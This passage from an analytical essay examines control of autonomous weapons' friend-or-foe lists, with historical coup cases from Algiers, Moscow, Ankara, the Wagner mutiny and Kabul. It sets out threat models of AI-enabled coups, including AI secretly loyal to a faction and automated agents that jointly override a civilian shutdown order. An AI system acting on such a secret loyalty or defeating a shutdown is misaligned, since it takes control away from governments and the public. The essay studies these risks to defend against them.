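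A legislature is more independent and controls the money. In late 2025, a draft defense bill would have held back half of NGC2's development funds until Congress had proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025). However, secrecy may let the executive choose which legislators to tell. By the summer of 1969, five senior members of Congress had heard about the Cambodian raids. Don Edwards, a member of the House committee that considered impeaching Nixon, later said in a debate that they were "very carefully selected" (WPA Film Library). A briefing is also a poor check if nobody can later prove that it took place. Members in the same debate disagreed about whether one of the five, Leslie Arends, had been told at all. The Pentagon testified that he had, but Arends reportedly could not remember it (WPA Film Library).

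Courts can order a government to hand over records, but somebody first has to know enough to sue. The American broadcaster NPR sued for the Pentagon's confidential review of possible civilian deaths in another raid in Syria, which took place in October 2019. *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (Estrin, 2023) reported the results nearly four years after the raid. A judge can read secret evidence in private, but the person who sued may be unable to respond to it.

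An ally makes a good witness because the commander has no authority over it. But it is also the riskiest reader of the entries themselves, because a threat library reveals what its owner knows about other countries' radars, possibly including the ally's own. An ally that took part in the same operation may also prefer not to examine the record closely.

The hash tree makes this choice easier, because a witness can hold the root without seeing any entries. If the software mixes a secret random number into each entry before hashing it, a witness can't test guesses about what an entry contains. The depot could then send its root every hour to the inspector, a legislative audit office, a court registry and an ally. The regular timing would also hide bursts of editing before an operation.

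Somebody outside the chain of command still has to read the entries, or the witnesses will preserve false ones. The best candidate is probably a small audit office with security clearances that reports directly to the legislature and has the right to choose which entries it reads and compare them with the weapons themselves. More people would then know the secrets, and one of them might leak something, but a commander who wanted to falsify the record would have to deceive auditors whose promotions, unlike Hal Knight's, do not depend on the commander.

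## Control of the lists in coups and mutinies

The officers who falsified the Cambodian bombing records were doing what their president wanted. In a coup or a mutiny, a faction stops obeying the government and may try to replace it. The argument that control of friend-or-foe lists could help such a faction runs like this:

1. Coups have needed many people to take part or stand aside.
2. A force made up largely of autonomous weapons needs fewer people.
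3. Such a force relies on stored identities and permissions to determine whom it obeys, protects and attacks.
4. A small group that controls those identities and permissions could therefore turn the force against the government, or stop it from defending the government.

Forethought, a research organization, published a detailed version of this argument in April 2025. It concerns machines that can fully replace soldiers and AI that outperforms the best human experts. Forethought names three risk factors. Leaders could replace their staff and troops with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could give the systems a secret loyalty. And a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack into weapons or design new ones.

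The first risk factor can arise without anyone breaking into the system or making a false entry. A military AI system needs a rule about whose orders count, and a head of state who is already commander-in-chief has an obvious case for being at the top. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under threat hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict.

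### Why plotters need other officers

Forethought puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at over 200, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Even these plotters depended on the inaction of people who could have resisted.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, draw on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who treats coups as a coordination problem. Most officers don't want to fight other soldiers or end up on the losing side, so each one's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, for instance by announcing it on the radio.

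Suppose ten battalions guard a capital and one of them starts a coup. Each of the other nine commanders will join once enough battalions are taking part. The least reluctant will join when one battalion is taking part, the next when two are, and so on up to nine. Each battalion that joins persuades the next commander, so the coup succeeds without a fight. But if the least reluctant commander waits for two battalions instead of one, nobody joins and the coup fails, even though the other eight commanders are as willing to join as before.

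This suggests an objection to the first premise: if soldiers mostly follow the apparent winner, their consciences are a weaker safeguard than Forethought implies, and a weapon that reliably refused unlawful orders might do better than a frightened conscript. But the soldiers' uncertainty is also a safeguard, because it makes a coup dangerous to start. Machines that follow whoever has the right permission would remove that safeguard, since they don't wait to see what the other machines do.

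### Machines that don't hesitate

Suppose autonomous weapons replace six of those nine battalions. The three remaining commanders are the most reluctant, and want to see seven, eight and nine battalions taking part before they join. A plotter who leads one battalion and controls the permissions of all six automated ones starts with seven. That is enough for the first of the three commanders to join, which brings in the second and then the third.

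Public sources describe no army that has automated so much of its force, but the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in 2026, according to Wilkins, who reported on an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes the Pentagon's "AI-first" approach, which includes battle management and decision support. Such software often only advises people, who can still refuse to act on its advice.

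People still have to fuel, arm and repair the weapons, and they could refuse to do that too. Pamuk and Coskun (2016) reported that rebel fighter jets stayed in the air through the night during Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 because the plotters had commandeered a tanker plane. Without the tanker crew, the jets would have had to land.

The need for fuel and repairs would probably defeat a faction that had to hold a country for months, but it is less of an obstacle to a short coup. The Algiers putsch of 1961 lasted about three days and the Turkish attempt less than one. A weapon that a loyal mechanic serviced the week before may not need servicing again until the fighting is over. Forethought also expects robots to do much of the physical work eventually.

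### Separate networks and local switches

The third premise overstates how uniform armed forces are. One office issues radio keys, another keeps the target database, a foreign supplier may write the threat library, and older equipment may not connect to any of them. If the six automated battalions in the example used two separate systems, with three battalions on each, a plotter who controlled one system would start with only four battalions, too few to persuade any of the three commanders.

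Rulers have long divided their human forces for the same reason, by keeping a presidential guard or an armed police force outside the army's command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin found that it makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, but that creating a new rival force can provoke officers into attempting one.

Forethought proposes two ways of dividing control over autonomous weapons. Many junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so a general would have to persuade the officers to join a coup. Or a large group of weapons could act together but accept only orders that several people had approved, perhaps with a court able to veto those orders.

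Systems that look separate may depend on the same key-issuing office, satellite network or image model. Dividing permissions among several systems can also create combinations that nobody has checked. Sahoo and Shenk analyzed an imaginary government computing network run by five automated agents. No single agent could defeat a civilian order to keep a program shut down, but 10 of the 31 possible groups (counting single agents as groups) could. Reviewing each agent on its own, starting from normal conditions, would have missed this. Sahoo and Shenk worked by hand on one invented design and ran no experiment, so the fraction doesn't show how often real systems have this weakness.

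A local override lets a loyal crew reject a false list from a disloyal headquarters, but it also lets a disloyal crew reject a correct list. Forethought recommends giving every autonomous weapon a remote off-switch that works even if the weapon's neural network misbehaves. Someone must also control the off-switch, and a faction with its own infantry may only need to turn off the weapons that would have stopped it. Disabling weapons is generally easier than redirecting them, because the faction doesn't have to give them workable orders afterward.

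The most encouraging objection is that tampering with a list may be detected early. A faction that changes a list weeks before a coup risks discovery in a routine comparison or test. If it waits until the night of the coup, it has less time to correct its own mistakes. But detection helps only if the people who notice can respond. During the July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, civilian air traffic controllers in Ankara knew within about half an hour that something was wrong, but they could not stop the jets.

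### When the government is the faction

The usual remedy for mutiny is to give the central government tighter control over keys, codes and lists. This protects an elected government from its generals, but it also helps a president who refuses to leave office. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls a takeover by people already in power a "self-coup" and includes it among the ways someone could seize control of military AI. A leader could cite the danger of a coup to justify putting allies in charge of the lists.

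This does not require very advanced technology either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across different types of government and found that centralized data and heavy reliance on automation can strengthen authoritarian practices under any type, even when the AI is not especially accurate. Sahoo and Shenk consider a gradual consolidation of power more likely than a sudden coup. That seems right for established democracies, where an incumbent can use a series of lawful appointments to replace the people who approve a list.

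Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a domestic rebellion. The weapons could still fight foreign invaders on home soil, so someone would have to define who counts as an invader. A government that controlled the definition could label protesters as foreign fighters.

Critics can also fairly say that the four-step argument leaves out resistance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that AI may concentrate power but argues that concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Past coups and mutinies show who corrected what, and whether codes or lists played any part.

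### Two orders for one bomb: Algiers, 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, French generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers. About 1,000 miles south, at Reggan in the Sahara, a team was preparing France's fourth nuclear test, planned for 1 May. In *A "Nuclear Coup"?*, Tertrais uses official documents and the memories of people who were there to reconstruct what followed.

President Charles de Gaulle learned of the coup early on 22 April and had the test brought forward. General Maurice Challe, who led the rebels, wanted it delayed. According to Yves Rocard, a leading scientist in the nuclear program, Challe telephoned General Jean Thiry, who ran the test and knew him well, and asked him to "keep it for us, it will always be useful".

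Thiry's position was awkward because the site had two chains of command. It answered to Paris for the tests, but to the Sahara regional command for defense and public order. The general in charge of that command had joined the rebels and told every unit in the area to obey Challe. The site's supplies came from Algiers. Bulletins on the base quoted statements from both sides, and some soldiers openly sympathized with the coup.

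Thiry hesitated for about a day, and an unfavorable wind forecast for 24 April also gave him a reason to wait. His team exploded the device at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April, in a sandstorm. The rebel generals had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew. Pierre Billaud, the engineer in charge of the device, put its yield at 0.7 kilotons, below the expected 15.

Tertrais finds that de Gaulle wanted the bomb exploded mainly to show who was in charge, rather than to keep it out of rebel hands, as a popular version of the story has it. Fear of a seizure probably did influence Thiry. Tertrais concludes that the device was never really at risk. The rebels had no plan to capture it, and they could hardly have used it as a weapon, since a mechanism inside the test tower had to assemble it. The military held the key to that mechanism, which is not very reassuring in a military revolt,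 because the key's security would have depended on the loyalty of the officers who held it.

Thiry had to choose between two superiors. He knew who had sent each order, so authentication was not the problem, but he had no code or list to determine which one to follow. Billaud suggests that Thiry may have used the forecast as a pretext for waiting to see which side would win, which would fit Singh's theory, but Tertrais finds Thiry's exact thinking difficult to assess.

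### Passes and briefcases: Moscow, 1991

At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August 1991, the KGB, the Soviet secret police, cut the telephone lines to the Crimean residence where the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was on vacation. The officers on duty with his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorizing the use of nuclear weapons, were among those who lost contact with Moscow. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates their testimony to the prosecutors who investigated the coup.

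The next morning, the officers' commander arrived with the relief crew. A border guard colonel told them that their passes were no longer valid and sent them away. The plotters had separated the president from the nuclear forces without a nuclear code, because they controlled the telephone exchange and the list of people allowed through the gate. That evening the officers flew to Moscow with the briefcase, its memory erased.

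Accounts differ on who could still have launched a missile. The colonel in charge of the briefcase officers testified that the whole command system was disabled without the president's terminal. But the head of the Soviet military-industrial commission said the General Staff could order a retaliatory strike without the president. Both may be partly true if the colonel was describing the normal procedure.

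The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had their own briefcases. The introduction to *Nuclear Weapons*, the volume that includes Tertrais's chapter, reports that the plotters at one point held all three. According to Tsypkin, this was of little use to them, because operators in Moscow deactivated the other two briefcases once Gorbachev's vanished. The heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force, who doubted that the coup would succeed, had reportedly agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces.

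Moiseyev said soon afterward that he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was held captive, according to The Moscow Times. The change could have been a safeguard or a danger, depending on whose side he was on. Tsypkin counts him among the coup's supporters. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported the same thing but published a correction the next day. The National Security Archive (2021) notes that Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about nuclear control in September and was not reassured.

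Tsypkin argues that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize the strategic weapons, and that the weakness was political, because officers were used to giving way to the KGB. The case is good evidence for dividing control among several posts. But the plotters could not use the briefcases because particular operators and commanders chose not to help them, and automating those posts would have removed that choice.

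Russia's later presidents seem to have drawn a narrower lesson. Boris Yeltsin broke up the KGB. Vladimir Putin kept the leadership's bodyguards and telephone lines outside the KGB's main successor, under an agency that answers only to the president. This makes it harder for the secret police to isolate a president, but it also helps a president ignore everyone else.

### A borrowed airline identity: Turkey, 2016

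On the evening of 15 July 2016, F-16s from the Akinci air base flew low over Ankara. Civilian controllers telephoned the base and were told that the jets had taken off with "IFF transponders switched off", according to The Aviationist's *All the details about the air ops and aerial battle over Turkey* (2016). This made the jets harder for the controllers to identify, but it isn't evidence of which keys they carried or how any missile battery labeled them.

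President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was flying to Istanbul in a government Gulfstream. The Aviationist reports that the plane used a Turkish Airlines call sign, THY 8456. Osborne (2016), in *President Erdogan's jet disguised itself as civilian aircraft*, says that its pilots had also switched the transponder to match an airliner's. Civilian transponder signals aren't authenticated, so the lawful government was able to benefit from a false identity that night.

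It is doubtful that the disguise saved the president. A former military officer told Reuters that at least two rebel F-16s had locked their radars on the Gulfstream and on two F-16s protecting it, and that it was "a mystery" why they didn't fire (Osborne, in an earlier article). If the rebels had found the plane and recognized its escorts, they are very unlikely to have mistaken it for an airliner, since airliners don't fly with fighter escorts. The Aviationist doubts that the rebels had a real lock and suggests that they feared hitting a passenger jet. The War Zone's *The Harrowing Tale of Erdogan's Aerial Escape to Istanbul* finds the official story suspiciously convenient.

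In Anixneuseis' *Maverick F-16 combat pilot exposed false claim*, a pilot denies that there was any plan to intercept the president and alleges that investigators altered radio transcripts. bne IntelliNews' *Erdogan's son-in-law offers new revelations on 10th anniversary of failed coup* (2026) reports a claim that Erdoğan's son-in-law, Berat Albayrak, made at an event for the anniversary. He said that one of the president's two pilots had belonged to the movement the government blames for the coup and had tried to divert the plane. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the matter, and the outcome can be explained without either.

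The National Interest's *This Jet Kept Turkish President Erdogan in Power during a Coup Attempt* reports that most of the other air bases declined to help the president. The base at Konya sent F-16s as escorts but refused to let them shoot down rebel jets. Jets from Eskişehir bombed the runway at Akinci early the next morning. Commanders in the same air force thus made different choices. If one office had been able to disable every loyal jet remotely, the runway might have stayed open.

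### The same equipment on both sides: Wagner, 2023

The Wagner fighters who marched toward Moscow on 24 June 2023 shot down several Russian military aircraft. Aviation Week's *Wagner Forces Shoot Down Russian Airborne Command Post Inside Russia* reports that one was an Il-22M airborne command post and that all ten people aboard died. Oryx (2023), a site that counts equipment losses from photographs and video, listed nine equipment losses on the government's side, six of them destroyed, and warned that the true number was probably much higher. DFRLab's *Documenting equipment losses from the 2023 Wagner mutiny* says nearly a dozen air force pilots died.

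Wagner used Russian air defense equipment, including the Pantsir, a truck that carries a radar, guns and missiles. The Economist wrote soon after the mutiny that there was no information about how the crews brought the aircraft down. They may have aimed by eye, ignored a friend label, switched off the IFF or never had it working. Public accounts don't settle this, so the mutiny is not evidence that anyone changed a key or a list.

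Wagner shot down Russian aircraft during its mutiny even though it had fought beside them in Ukraine and used equipment from the same factories. If any of the launchers had a block against firing on Russian aircraft, it failed or the crew bypassed it. A government that relies on such a block to restrain its own troops should test it against a crew that is trying to bypass it.

### The friend lists left in Kabul

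When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they captured records that the fallen government and its foreign backers had kept about people on their own side. Human Rights Watch reported in March 2022 that these included identity and payroll systems containing fingerprints, iris scans, photographs, occupations, home addresses and the names of relatives.

The Afghan army and police payroll was a friend list in the ordinary sense that the government used it to decide whom to pay. Officials had added biometric checks partly because commanders were collecting wages for soldiers who didn't exist. The checks made the list more accurate, which also made it more dangerous to the people on it. The Taliban could leave every entry unchanged and arrest people for being listed as employees.

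It is uncertain how often the Taliban used the captured data. Human Rights Watch said its research suggested that they may already have done so in some cases. Its caution is justified, because a fighter who scans a man's eyes could be searching a captured database, building a new one or trying to frighten him. Having a scanner also doesn't prove that he has access to the records it was meant to search.

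The evidence about ordinary employment records is stronger. In November 2021, Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces who had surrendered to the Taliban or been caught by them. It said the Taliban had searched the old government's employment records to find people. Taliban leaders had also told former soldiers to register for letters guaranteeing their safety, and fighters detained and killed some who came. But the research covered four of Afghanistan's 34 provinces and relied mainly on interviews. It can't establish how many of the 47 men the Taliban found through records rather than through neighbors who recognized them.

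The case complicates the advice to keep a permanent record of every change, because an append-only log of a friend list preserves the name of everyone who was ever on it, including people who left years ago. One answer is to encrypt the entries and destroy the key if the enemy is about to capture them. But anyone who can destroy the key could do so to hide a crime, so destroying it should also require several people's approval, which may be hard to get if some of them are already fleeing.

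### Two claimants to lawful command

Suppose the depot receives two new friend lists for its gun on the same afternoon, one signed by the president and the other by the vice president, who says the president is too ill to govern. Both signatures are genuine, so authentication can't determine which list the gun should use. The gun will follow whatever rule its designers chose years earlier. The table applies four possible rules to Algiers and Moscow.

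| Rule | Algiers, 1961 | Moscow, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the office-holder | Follow de Gaulle | Unclear; Gorbachev was a captive and the vice president claimed his office |
| Obey the law | Follow de Gaulle | Depends on whether Gorbachev was really ill |
| Freeze all changes | Leave the device unexploded, as Challe wanted | Leave the plotters' two briefcases working |
| Require several institutions to agree | Wait for institutions in Paris | The vice president needs support from parliament or another body |

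Obeying the office-holder is a clear rule, and it would have spared Thiry his day of hesitation. It fails when the office-holder stages the coup, or when a faction captures both the president and the president's signing key.

An AI system told to obey the law needs a way to interpret it, and Forethought considers three. If the system follows what the people who wrote its rules intended, it may act on intentions that nobody else can see. If it defers to a committee or a court, its members could use the system to seize power. If it makes its own reasonable reading of the text, a clever plotter may find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing the rules against as many unusual cases as possible, which would help with foreseeable disputes.

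Some disputes depend on facts rather than law. The Soviet plotters announced that Gorbachev was ill, and if that had been true, the vice president would have had a much better claim to take over. The officers with the briefcase didn't believe it, because they knew he was healthy and about to fly to Moscow. A machine that received information only through channels the plotters controlled would have had no such evidence that the announcement was false.

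A freeze on all changes avoids choosing between the claimants but favors whoever edited the list last. It also keeps mutineers on the friend list. In the earlier example, freezing the keys would let all 12 mutinous aircraft go on identifying themselves as friends. If claiming office is enough to start a freeze, anyone can do so to stop the government from updating its defenses.

Requiring several institutions to agree would have been a real obstacle to the Soviet coup plotters in 1991. The vice president's claim needed the approval of a legislature he couldn't rely on, and its speaker, Anatoly Lukyanov, took part in the plotters' discussions but refused to join their committee. But a faction can arrest an institution's members or keep them from meeting, and one hostile institution may be able to block a lawful government's response to a mutiny. If the same party or patron chose everyone involved,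 their agreement is a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

None of the four rules works for every kind of change, so it makes sense to combine them. Changes that let a weapon fire at more people, such as removing friends, adding foes or switching the default to "hostile", could require the agreement of several institutions. A local commander could still order a weapon to stop firing. This would leave some mutineers safe from the government's autonomous weapons, and a faction with enough infantry might walk past guns that had stopped firing. Human soldiers would then have to decide whether to resist, as they did in Algiers and Ankara. For weapons near a capital, that is probably the better risk to take. Air defenses on a border have to keep working during a succession dispute, so they would need a narrow list of foreign threats, approved beforehand, that neither claimant could change alone.
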